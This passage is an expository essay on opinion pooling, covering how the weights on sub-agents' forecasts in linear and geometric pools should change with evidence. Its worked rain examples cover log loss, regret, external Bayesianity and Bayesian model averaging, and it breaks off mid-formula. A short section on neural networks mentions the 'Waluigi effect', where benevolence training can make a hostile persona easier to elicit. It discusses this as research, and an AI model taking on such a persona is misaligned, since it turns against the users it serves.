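# How weights on sub-agents should change as evidence arrives

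## Sub-agents, pooled beliefs and how predictions are scored

A composite agent forms its beliefs by combining the beliefs of several sub-agents. Each sub-agent issues its own probability forecasts and has a non-negative weight that sets its share of influence on the combined forecast. The weights sum to one. The sub-agents may be members of a committee, rival statistical models inside one program, or traders in a market. They may also be parts of a single person. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) mentions someone who has to reconcile different "selves", with conflicting opinions on the safety of mountaineering, before deciding on a hike.

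As outcomes come in, the sub-agents build up track records. Should a sub-agent that has predicted better than another get more weight, and how fast should the weights change? Intuitively, the answer to the first question is mostly yes. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine two equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then read in the newspaper that Sugar won. Elkin and Pettigrew find it natural that Daniel's opinion about today's race should now get more weight than Fang's.

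How fast the weights should change is more contentious. *On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew 2016) discusses a case from the philosopher Julia Staffel. Nate and Ann are polling experts who have been equally accurate throughout their careers, so each gets weight 0.5. Ann now gives some proposition probability 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it turns out true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, immediately moves the weights to 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Nate. If Ann then gives a second proposition probability 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, their combined probability is 0.74, so Nate's doubts have little effect. Staffel thinks this is far too large a shift for one miss. Pettigrew agrees that it is counterintuitive but accepts it.

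Several fields have studied this problem, mostly in separate vocabularies. In statistics it is part of the study of opinion pooling, whose best-known formula Dietrich and List trace to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies programs that repeatedly forecast, see the outcome and adjust. It compares their losses with those of the best "expert" they could have followed. In betting markets, traders' wealth can determine the weights. Beygelzimer and Langford (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that the market price is a wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs when every trader bets to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. Most recently, theorists have modelled agents as coalitions. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep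 Neural Networks*, represent an agent, which may be a person or a language model, as a pool of sub-agents, each a probability distribution over outcomes. Their definition describes the agent at a single timestep and takes the weights as inputs, so it doesn't specify where the weights come from.

### Two ways to pool

A small example shows how the rules differ. Every day, sub-agent A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and sub-agent B gives it 0.4. They start with equal weights of 0.5. Unlike real forecasters, A and B never change their numbers, so any change in the combined forecast must come from the weights. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, proved a long-run result showing that the initial weights, equal or not, need to be chosen carefully.

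The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. If sub-agent i gives outcome x the probability pᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, then

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x).

For rain, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. With weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, the forecast rises to 0.7.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds:

p(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z,

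where Z is the sum of the same product over all the outcomes. Dividing by Z is necessary because geometric averages of probabilities generally fall short of one in total. In the example, the geometric average for rain is √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.566 and for a dry day √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.346. These add up to 0.912, and 0.566 ÷ 0.912 ≈ 0.62. With only two outcomes there is a shortcut through odds: A's odds on rain are 4 to 1, B's are 2 to 3, and their geometric mean is about 1.63 to 1, which is again 0.62.

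The gap of 0.02 hardly matters here. A linear pool with weight 0.55 on A would also give 0.62, so nobody could tell a different formula from a different weight using one rain forecast. With three or more outcomes, the formulas can be told apart. Elkin and Pettigrew take two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One puts 1/6 on heavy rain and 1/3 on light rain, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool keeps "no rain" at 0.5. The geometric pool raises it to about 0.515, above what either forecaster believes, because it gives less probability to the outcomes they disagree about. If the only outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the geometric pool gives 0.5 again, so its result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided.

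Lee and colleagues point out that any sub-agent with positive weight, however small, has a veto in the geometric pool. If it gives an outcome probability zero, the product is zero, so the pool also gives that outcome probability zero. The linear pool has no veto and behaves like a lottery in which one sub-agent is drawn with probability equal to its weight and its forecast is used. Economists call this a random dictatorship.

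### Log loss, regret and relative entropy

Adjusting weights to performance requires a way to measure it. The usual measure here is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. If it rains, A's loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and B's is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. With equal weights on A and B, the two pools give the following results.

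| | Probability of rain | Log loss on a wet day | Log loss on a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Sub-agent B | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Geometric pool | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A's loss on its bad day is about seven times its loss on its good day, and a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite loss.

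Log loss also rewards honesty, which some plausible scores don't. Pettigrew's example is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Someone who believes that rain has probability 0.8 expects an absolute error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 from reporting 0.8, but only 0.2 from reporting certainty, so they expect a better score if they exaggerate. Under log loss, the same person expects about 0.50 nats from reporting 0.8 and 0.54 from reporting 0.9, and any report other than 0.8 has a higher expected loss. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper". Squared error is also strictly proper. If weights were based on an improper score, a sub-agent could expect to gain weight by misreporting its beliefs.

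A total loss over time is hard to interpret without a comparison. Regret is the composite agent's total loss minus that of a stated comparison, most often the best single sub-agent in hindsight. For example, over five days, four of them wet, A's losses sum to 2.50 nats and B's to 4.18. A composite agent that keeps equal weights in the linear pool loses 2.96 nats, so its regret against A, the better of the two, is 0.46 nats.

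Regret can also be negative. Over ten days with six wet, A loses 7.78 nats and B loses 7.54, but the equal-weight linear pool loses only 6.73. Its regret against the better sub-agent is −0.81, because its constant forecast of 0.6 matched the fraction of wet days and neither sub-agent's forecast did. Its regret over the same days is exactly zero against the best fixed mixture of A and B, which is a tougher comparison. A claim that a rule has "low regret" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

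Relative entropy, or KL divergence, does for expectations what regret does for records. It is the extra log loss one should expect per forecast from using a distribution p when the true one is q:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) ÷ p(x)], summed over the outcomes x.

If the true chance of rain is 0.8, the linear pool's forecast of 0.6 has an expected log loss that is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.0915 nats a day higher than that of A's forecast. Over five days the difference is 0.46, which equals the regret from the five-day record because four wet days in five matches a 0.8 chance of rain. B's expected loss is 0.335 nats a day higher than A's. The order of the two distributions matters, since forecasting 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6 gives an expected loss about 0.105 nats a day higher than forecasting 0.6.

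Lee and colleagues derive each of the two pools as the distribution p that minimises a weighted sum of relative entropies. The linear pool minimises w₁D(p₁‖p) + … + wₙD(pₙ‖p), where D(pᵢ‖p) is how much the pooled forecast p would lose if sub-agent i were right. The geometric pool reverses the roles and minimises w₁D(p‖p₁) + … + wₙD(p‖pₙ), where D(p‖pᵢ) is how much sub-agent i's forecast would lose if the pooled forecast were right.

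*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reaches the same pair by a second route. It matches each proper score with its own pooling method, so the quadratic score goes with the linear pool and the log score with the geometric pool. Part of its argument concerns a forecaster who earns a score and pays subcontracted experts by the same score, in proportion to their weights. In the rain example, the geometric pool's log loss is 0.092 nats below the average loss of A and B, whether or not it rains. The linear pool's margin is 0.144 nats on a dry day but only 0.059 on a wet one, so a forecaster who wants the best guaranteed margin would choose the geometric pool.

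The linear pool can be compatible with log loss. If exactly one sub-agent's model is true, and each sub-agent's weight is the probability that its model is the true one, then the probability of rain is the weighted arithmetic average of the sub-agents' probabilities, however the prediction is scored. Which argument applies depends on what the weights are supposed to represent.

### Three things a weight can mean

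A weight can be interpreted as the probability that a sub-agent's model is the true one, as in Bayesian model averaging. Bayes' rule then determines how the weights change. Pettigrew relies on this interpretation in his answer to Staffel. Suppose you know that a trick coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and you have watched 500 heads and 500 tails. You should consider the two biases equally likely. After one more head, you should consider the 80% bias four times as likely as the 20% bias, which is the jump that seemed so unfair to Nate. But one tail would then make the two biases equally likely again.

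The reply is sound for the coin, but the coin is an unusual case. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, anyone who had allowed for a fair coin would be nearly certain that the coin was fair. The weights swing between 20% and 80% only because the set-up rules out every other bias. Nate and Ann may both have the wrong model of elections, and A and B may both be wrong about the rain. When all the sub-agents may be wrong, it is awkward to put a number on "the probability that this one is true".

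Weight can also measure skill. Dietrich and List suggest that an expert's weight could reflect competence, and Pettigrew, outside the coin example, speaks of expertise or reliability. Some methods compute weights directly from test results. The Classical Model for expert judgment, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, combines a score for statistical accuracy and a score for informativeness into each expert's weight. More often the weight is a loose expression of trust that somebody supplies from outside the model. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, finds this odd, since trust should itself be a matter of belief. He shows that, for two peers and one proposition and under certain modelling assumptions, the weight equals a quantity from jury theory: the chance that someone votes for a proposition when it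 is true, minus the chance that they do so when it is false. For a juror who votes yes to 70% of true propositions and 40% of false ones, this difference is 0.3.

A model is either true or not, so old evidence about it stays relevant, but a forecaster can get better or worse. That is a reason to give a forecaster's older results less weight, which Bayes' rule for a fixed set of models does not do. Skill also varies by subject, which the linear pool handles poorly. Dietrich and List note that giving a sub-agent different weights for different events can produce "probabilities" that no longer add up properly, so a specialist gets a single weight for everything on the agenda.

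Finally, a weight can be a share of control. This is literally true under the lottery reading of the linear pool, and in a market where a trader's wealth determines their influence on the price. Control can be assigned for reasons other than accuracy. Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic reasons for a pooling method, which favour the more competent, from procedural reasons, which are about representing everybody fairly and may require equal weights whatever the track record. A rule suited to control might therefore leave the weights as agreed, or change them only through bets that the sub-agents chose to make.

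These readings can produce identical numbers. Beygelzimer and Langford found that the price in their market changes exactly as if it were updated by Bayes' rule, although the market works by moving money between participants. The difference matters when a weight gets very small. Suppose B's weight falls to 0.001 after a run of wet days. If the weight is the probability that B's model of rain is true, the low weight is a conclusion about rain. If it is B's share of control, B has also lost almost all its influence on every other question the composite agent forecasts, including any on which B was the better judge.

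## Keeping the weights fixed

The simplest policy is to keep the weights fixed. The sub-agents may revise their forecasts as outcomes come in, but each keeps its original share of influence however well or badly it predicts. Bayes' rule requires this policy in a geometric pool but conflicts with it in a linear pool.

### Why a linear pool has to move its weights

The conflict appears when the pool covers two days. A treats the days as independent, with a 0.8 probability of rain on each, so it gives two wet days a probability of 0.64. B gives them 0.16. With equal weights, the linear pool gives two wet days 0.40 and rain today 0.60. Its probability of rain tomorrow, given rain today, is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.667. But if it rains today and the composite agent pools the forecasts for tomorrow with the old weights, it gets 0.60.

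The same thing happens with any evidence E. Conditioning the linear pool on E gives

p(x | E) = [w₁p₁(x and E) + … + wₙpₙ(x and E)] ÷ [w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)].

Since pᵢ(x and E) equals pᵢ(E) × pᵢ(x | E), the result is again a linear pool, this time of the updated forecasts pᵢ(x | E), with the weights

wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ(E) ÷ [w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)].

So Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the sub-agent gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. After one wet day, A's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3 and B's is 1/3, which gives the forecast of 0.667. The weights stay the same only if every sub-agent with nonzero weight gave the evidence the same probability.

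An agent that keeps the linear weights fixed can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose it buys and sells bets at the prices its pooled probabilities make fair. This morning it pays £40 for a ticket worth £100 if today and tomorrow are both wet, and sells for £36 a ticket that pays £60 if today is wet. If today is dry, both tickets are worthless and the agent is £4 down. If today is wet, it pays out £60, then sells its own ticket at the new fair price of 0.6 × £100 = £60, and is still £4 down. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Groupthink* (2015), Russell, Buchak and Hawthorne extended the standard Dutch-book argument from individuals to groups, and concluded that a group's probabilities should change by conditioning.

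Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), calls the failure to condition "a death penalty for the averaging rule". That verdict depends on Dietrich's assumption that the group's beliefs at any time are a function of its members' current beliefs. A linear pool with changing weights doesn't satisfy this assumption. A and B forecast 0.8 and 0.4 whether the previous day was wet or dry, but the pool should differ between the two cases because that day's weather changes their records. An agent that remembers those records can average and still obey Bayes' rule.

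### Why a geometric pool can keep them

For the geometric pool, the calculation has to run over complete outcomes, meaning outcomes that settle every question on the agenda, such as "wet today, dry tomorrow". When sub-agent i learns E, its probability for each complete outcome x inside E becomes pᵢ(x) ÷ pᵢ(E), and its probability for everything outside E becomes zero. Pooling these updated forecasts with the old weights gives each x inside E a value proportional to

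[p₁(x) ÷ p₁(E)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ(x) ÷ pₙ(E)]^wₙ = [p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ] ÷ [p₁(E)^w₁ × … × pₙ(E)^wₙ].

The divisor on the right is the same for every x, so it cancels in the rescaling. This leaves the original geometric pool, restricted to E and rescaled, which is the pool conditioned on E. In the rain example, the geometric pool assigns probability 0.385 to two wet days and 0.620 to rain today. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.620 for rain tomorrow, so a wet day leaves the forecast unchanged.

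The quantity pᵢ(E) measures how well sub-agent i predicted the evidence. It ends up in the weights in the linear pool but cancels in the geometric pool.

This result doesn't hold if each event is pooled separately. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each event separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Separate pooling also makes the answer depend on whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while the other does the reverse. Pooled separately, heavy rain gets 0.24 and rain of any kind gets 0.5, so heavy rain given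 rain should be 0.48. But if the forecasters first learn that it is raining, they give heavy rain 1/3 and 2/3, which pool to 0.5. Pooling all three outcomes together gives 0.5 in either order.

### The theorems and their conditions

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the definition to a 1964 paper by Madansky. Genest proved the best-known theorem in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984). It concerns a group whose members share a likelihood, meaning they agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis but not on how probable the hypotheses are. The theorem states that, under certain regularity conditions, the geometric pool with non-negative weights that sum to one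 is the only externally Bayesian rule.

Sub-agents can share a likelihood and still have predicted the data very differently. A and B agree that "wet today, dry tomorrow" makes rain today certain, but they gave that sequence different probabilities beforehand, and so gave different probabilities to rain today.

Two years later, Genest and colleagues characterised all externally Bayesian formulas and gave conditions under which the group's opinion has the geometric form. As Dietrich points out, the full class also includes geometric rules whose weights depend on the members' opinions in certain systematic ways, provided no probability or likelihood can be zero. But even these rules don't let the agent raise A's weight to reward it for a wet day. Moving A's geometric weight from 1/2 to 2/3 would raise the forecast for tomorrow to 0.69, but the agent's own probabilities for two-day sequences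 had committed it to 0.62.

Dietrich then considers evidence that only some members learn, and evidence outside the set of events that the group forecasts. For example, a group with opinions only about the weather might hear a radio forecast. The group has no probability for "the radio predicts rain", but its members can multiply their probability for each kind of weather by the chance of hearing that forecast in such weather. Under the following rules, the group's beliefs change by conditioning. The weights need not sum to one unless noted in the table.

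| Who learns the evidence | Evidence is an event the group forecasts | Evidence is outside what the group forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Geometric, at least one weight above zero | Geometric, weights sum to one |
| Exactly one member | Geometric, every weight above zero | Plain product, every weight equal to one |
| Any members | Geometric, every weight above zero | No rule works |

The theorems assume a finite number of outcomes, more than two, and at least one outcome to which every member gives a positive probability. Most also need two mild conditions: if all members think every outcome equally likely, so does the group, and small changes in members' opinions never make the group's beliefs jump. Linear averaging with fixed weights satisfies both conditions but fails.

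The right-hand column follows from counting how many times the evidence enters the pool. Suppose the radio forecast is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. If A and B both hear it, A's odds on rain rise from 4 to 12 and B's from 2/3 to 2. With weights of 1/2 each, the pooled odds also triple, from 1.63 to 4.90. If only A hears it, the pooled odds rise by a factor of √3, to 2.83, which is less than the evidence warrants. Multiplying the two sets of odds without weights would give the correct factor of 3 when only A hears the forecast, but a factor of 9 when both do.

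Private evidence matters for a composite agent whose sub-agents watch different data. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) covers groups whose members started from a common prior and whose private information is independent given each hypothesis. It shows that the group's probability for each hypothesis should be proportional to the product of its n members' current probabilities, divided by the prior raised to the power n − 1. If independent evidence has moved each of two sub-agents from 0.5 to 0.7, the group should be at about 0.84, whereas both of the usual pools would stay at 0.7. The formula has no weights to set, but it needs the prior, which neither of the usual pools uses.

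### No credit for having predicted the evidence

A critic in an online exchange about pooling forecasts argued that external Bayesianity is undesirable in a rule that treats the forecasters equally. A gave today's rain twice the probability that B did, so the rain is evidence that A is more credible, and the rule should no longer treat them equally. But the geometric pool must keep the same weights, as if the agent had learned nothing about either forecaster. After ten wet days in a row, it still gives rain a probability of 0.62, whereas Bayes' rule would have moved the linear weights to 1,024 to 1 in A's favour.

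The reply in that exchange was that new evidence about the forecasters should change their weights, but pooling their forecasts provides no such evidence. This seems wrong to me as a general defence, since rain can itself be evidence about the forecasters.

If the composite agent thinks that either A or B has the true model of the weather, its odds on A's model should change by the factor p_A(E) ÷ p_B(E), which is 2 for a wet day. The odds stay the same only when A and B gave the evidence the same probability. For Elkin and Pettigrew's two forecasters, a dry day doesn't change the odds, because both gave it a probability of 1/2, but heavy rain doubles the odds on the forecaster who gave it 1/3.

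However, an equal-weight geometric pool of A and B is a third model, in which each day is wet with probability 0.62, independently of the others, rather than a belief that one of the two is right. Someone certain of this third model would have no reason to raise the forecast after one wet day, or after ten. The agent obeys Bayes' rule, but it can't learn whether A or B is right because it committed to the compromise in advance.

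Keeping the weights fixed does less harm if the sub-agents learn. A and B are an extreme case because they never change their forecasts. Suppose instead that A remembers four wet days and one dry one, B remembers two wet and three dry, and each forecasts the fraction of wet days in its memory. They start at 0.8 and 0.4 as before. After a wet day they move to 5/6 and 1/2, and the geometric pool with fixed weights rises from 0.62 to 0.69. After ten wet days it reaches 0.88. B still doesn't lose weight for its poor early forecasts, but its forecasts have largely caught up with A's, so reducing its weight would matter less.

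Past success is also no reason to raise an expert's weight if the cause of that success won't recur. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all watch the same evolving evidence, each looking at one random moment without knowing how late it is. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. If each expert's moment is random again on the next question, the best expert on this question has no advantage on that one, so equal weights should stay equal.

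One could also argue that the weights were never meant to reflect accuracy. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. If A and B have equal weights because each is entitled to an equal say, a wet day doesn't change that. This defence answers the complaint about credit, but the agent with fixed linear weights still loses its £4.

### Where the fixed weights come from

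None of these theorems determines what the weights should be. One approach is to derive them from a decision-maker's beliefs about the experts. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) considered a decision-maker who has a probability for an event and then hears several experts' probabilities for it. They found that a linear pool of the experts' probabilities and the decision-maker's own corresponds to Bayes' theorem when the decision-maker has specified only the average opinion to expect from the experts and requires the answer to meet a consistency condition.

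Romeijn considers two peers, Raquel and Quassim. Raquel's linear pooling can be a Bayesian update only if she expects Quassim's opinion, on average, to equal her own. If she expected him to be more confident, and put some trust in him, she should have become more confident before hearing from him.

Fixed weights can conflict with Bayes' rule when there are several experts. Romeijn cites a 2018 result by Bradley about experts who share your prior and have since learned more than you, so that you would adopt the opinion of any one of them if you heard it alone. For such experts, linear pooling is consistent with Bayes' rule only if they always agree. For example, if one expert has ruled an event out and another hasn't, you should rule it out too, but an average that gives the second expert any weight won't.

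These accounts explain the weight someone gives an opinion on hearing it, but they give little support for keeping that weight fixed afterwards. If Raquel's weight on Quassim summarises her beliefs about how his opinions relate to the truth, then finding out that he was right or wrong should normally change both those beliefs and the weight.

### A neural network as a pool with fixed weights

Lee and colleagues take the weights as given and ask when sub-agents benefit from being pooled. They apply this mainly to neural networks such as language models. The last layer of such a network typically gives each possible next token a score, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Adding scores therefore multiplies probabilities, so if several components each contribute a score, the network's output is a geometric pool.

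Training rewards these networks for the log probability they give to the text, and the paper accordingly defines a sub-agent's welfare from outcome x as ln pᵢ(x). A sub-agent thus prefers the outcomes it thinks likely. Its gain from joining the pool p is the difference in expected welfare:

Δᵢ = Σ p(x) ln pᵢ(x) − Σ pᵢ(x) ln pᵢ(x), summed over the outcomes x.

With only two outcomes, geometric pooling can't make one of two disagreeing sub-agents better off than it would be alone without making the other worse off. A prefers rain and B prefers dry weather, and the pooled forecast of 0.62 lies between theirs, so A loses 0.25 nats and B loses 0.09. If both had thought rain likely, the surer one would have lost. Linear pooling can't benefit one sub-agent without hurting another, however many outcomes there are. Its weighted sum of gains can't be positive, because a mixture is at least as spread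 out as its component distributions are on average.

With three or more outcomes, a geometric pool can benefit every sub-agent. Suppose two sub-agents both give dry weather 0.90. One gives light rain 0.08 and heavy rain 0.02, and the other swaps those two numbers. Their equal-weight geometric pool gives dry weather 0.918 and each kind of rain 0.041, and both sub-agents gain about 0.016 nats. They gain because the pool gives more probability to an outcome they both favour. The calculation doesn't depend on how often it is actually dry, so welfare in this sense doesn't measure accuracy. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of sub-agents, no choice of positive weights makes them all better off.

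The geometric pool also stays the same when several parts replace one sub-agent, provided that their weights add up to its weight and their own pool reproduces its forecast. A sub-agent therefore can't gain influence by being copied as long as the copies share the original weight. For example, replacing B with two copies weighted 0.25 each leaves the forecast at 0.62, while resetting all three weights to 1/3 would lower it to 0.55.

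The paper considers changes in the weights that start from outside, for example with a prompt, but not changes that a sub-agent gains by predicting well. Its example is the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be benevolent can make a hostile persona easier to elicit. Lee and colleagues raise the weight of a benevolent sub-agent while keeping the pooled distribution close to the original. If only one sub-agent opposes the benevolent side, and no sub-agent on that side loses weight, a large enough increase forces the opposing sub-agent's weight up as well.

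This leaves open whether the results about benefit and splitting would still hold under a rule that rewards performance. Simple cases suggest that they often wouldn't. Suppose that light rain falls in the example of the two sub-agents who both expect dry weather. Multiplying each weight by the probability that its sub-agent gave to light rain moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. At those weights the second sub-agent is about 0.029 nats worse off than it would be alone, so the two no longer both benefit.

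Splitting a sub-agent causes a similar problem. Suppose A is split into two parts, each with weight 0.25, and one gives rain odds of 16 to 1 while the other gives even odds. The parts pool to A's 4 to 1, so the overall forecast is still 0.62. But if it rains and each weight is multiplied by the probability its sub-agent gave to rain, the two parts end up with 0.64 of the total weight, whereas an undivided A would have had 0.667. Two identical copies of A would also have had 0.667 between them.

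## Bayesian model averaging: weights as probabilities of being right

The last two examples used Bayes' rule to change the weights once. Bayesian model averaging does so after every outcome, starting from prior probabilities that each sub-agent's model is the true one, which somebody chooses before seeing any data. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, give the version for an agent that forecasts one outcome at a time. Each round has four steps:

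1. Collect every sub-agent's probabilities for the next outcome.
2. Average them with the current weights, and issue the result as the forecast.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that its sub-agent gave to it.
4. Divide each product by the total, so that the weights again sum to one.

The total in step 4 is the probability that the pool assigned to the outcome, so a sub-agent gains weight whenever it assigned the outcome a higher probability than the pool did.

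As before, a wet day raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.667. If the next day is dry, the products are 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.133 for A and 0.333 × 0.6 = 0.2 for B. These sum to 0.333, so A's weight falls to 0.133 / 0.333 = 0.4.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Next forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| After a wet day | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| After a wet day and a dry day | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.560 |

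A ends up below its starting weight because a wet day doubles the odds on A, while a dry day divides them by three. The order of the days does not affect the final weights.

### The guarantee

Steps 3 and 4 imply that a sub-agent's new weight divided by its old weight equals pᵢ(x) ÷ p(x), the sub-agent's probability for the outcome divided by the pool's. If these ratios are multiplied together over T days, all the intermediate weights cancel:

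wᵢ(T) ÷ wᵢ(0) = Pᵢ ÷ P.

Here Pᵢ is the product of the probabilities that sub-agent i gave to the actual outcomes, and P is the same product for the pool. A forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of its product, so taking logarithms gives

(composite agent's total loss) − (sub-agent i's total loss) = ln [wᵢ(T) ÷ wᵢ(0)].

A sub-agent's final weight can't exceed one, so the composite agent's total loss is never more than ln [1 ÷ wᵢ(0)] above that of any sub-agent i, however long the run lasts. With two equally weighted sub-agents the limit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and with a thousand it is 6.9. The limit holds even if no sub-agent is right and the weather follows no stable pattern.

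In the two-day example, the composite agent loses 1.61 nats and B, the better sub-agent, loses 1.43. The difference of 0.18 is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), which agrees with the identity.

The identity also limits how well the composite agent can do. P is the average of the sub-agents' products, weighted by their starting weights, so it can't be larger than the largest product. The best sub-agent in hindsight therefore never ends with less weight than it started with, and regret against it is never negative. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, count this limit as a drawback because the composite agent gets no benefit from the other sub-agents' predictions.

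A linear pool with fixed weights has no such limit. Over the earlier ten days, six of them wet, the fixed equal-weight pool lost 6.73 nats, less than either sub-agent. Bayesian averaging would have lost 7.65 nats, slightly more than B's 7.54.

Koolen and de Rooij's distinction between two kinds of mixture explains the difference. Under the lottery reading of the linear pool, Bayesian averaging draws one sub-agent at the start and keeps it throughout, but the agent doesn't know which one was drawn. The other kind of mixture draws again each day. Both give a probability of 0.6 for rain today, but the probability of two wet days is 0.40 with a single draw and 0.36 with daily draws. An agent that believes in the daily draw can keep its linear weights at 0.5 forever without violating Bayes' rule. The agent that lost £4 in the previous section priced the two-day ticket as if there were a single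 draw, then priced the next day's rain as if there were a new draw.

### Where the weight ends up

Suppose that each day is wet with a fixed probability, independently of the other days. Call the true distribution q. The logarithm of A's weight divided by B's then changes by an average of

D(q‖p_B) − D(q‖p_A)

nats a day, which is B's relative entropy to the truth minus A's. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use the law of large numbers to show that the daily average of the actual changes converges to this figure. If one sub-agent has a lower relative entropy than all the others, it comes to dominate, and the others' weights shrink exponentially fast relative to its own.

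| True chance of rain | A's relative entropy | B's relative entropy | Sub-agent that dominates | Days for the average drift to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.335 | A | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.081 | B | 195 |
| 0.4 | 0.382 | 0 | B | 12 |

This argument doesn't require the lowest relative entropy to be zero, so it applies even if every sub-agent is wrong. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) credits early results of this kind to Berk, who assumed independent data, and extends them to data with complicated dependencies. In Shalizi's theorem, the long-run growth rate of a hypothesis's weight is the lowest relative entropy rate among the hypotheses minus its own. This growth rate is zero for the best hypothesis and negative for the rest. The theorem needs conditions that link the prior to the process generating the data,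 and Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone would be enough. Shalizi found the results through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing replicators and a hypothesis's fitness is proportional to the probability it gives the data.

In the first and last rows of the table, the true model is among the sub-agents, which statisticians call the "M-closed" case. Bayesian averaging suits this case very well. The guarantee covers the true model, so the composite agent's total loss is at most 0.69 nats more than that of someone who knew the true chance of rain from the start. The composite agent's forecasts also converge on the truth exponentially fast.

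In the middle row, no sub-agent has the true model. This is called an "M-open" case, a term that Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, attributes to Bernardo and Smith's 1994 book. Jewson notes that more data make a bad prior matter less but generally don't fix a wrong set of models.

### Rain on 60% of days

When it rains on 60% of days, the composite agent's equal weights give a first forecast of 0.6, which is exactly right and has the lowest expected loss of any forecast. As evidence arrives, the weights shift towards B, because its forecast of 0.4 is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy than A's 0.8. The log ratio of the weights moves by about 0.024 nats a day on average. At that rate, ignoring random variation, B leads by 100 to 1 after about 195 days. The composite forecast ends up near 0.4, where its expected loss is about 0.081 nats a day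 higher than if the weights had stayed equal, or about 30 nats a year.

The guarantee still holds, so the agent is never more than 0.69 nats worse off than B. But B is a poor standard of comparison here. The agent's regret against the equal mixture grows in proportion to time.

A small change in the climate can also change the agent's eventual forecast a lot. A and B are equally far from the truth when it rains on about 61.3% of days. If it rains on 60% of days, the agent eventually forecasts 0.4, and if it rains on 62%, the agent eventually forecasts 0.8. The mixtures that would be exactly right in these two climates are almost the same, with weights of 0.50 and 0.55 on A.

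Waxman and colleagues explain the collapse by separating two quantities that sound alike. One is the average of the sub-agents' losses, and the other is the loss of their average forecast. If A has weight w, then the first quantity, measured as expected daily loss above the best possible, is

0.105w + 0.081(1 − w).

The first quantity is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end, with all the weight on B. The second quantity is D(q‖p), where the pool p forecasts rain with probability 0.4 + 0.4w, and it follows a curve that falls to zero at w = 0.5. Bayesian averaging moves the weights towards the minimum of the first quantity, but the composite agent's actual loss is the second.

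A result that Jewson reviews makes this more precise. After T days, the Bayesian weights are the set of weights v that minimises

v₁L₁ + … + vₙLₙ + D(v‖w(0)),

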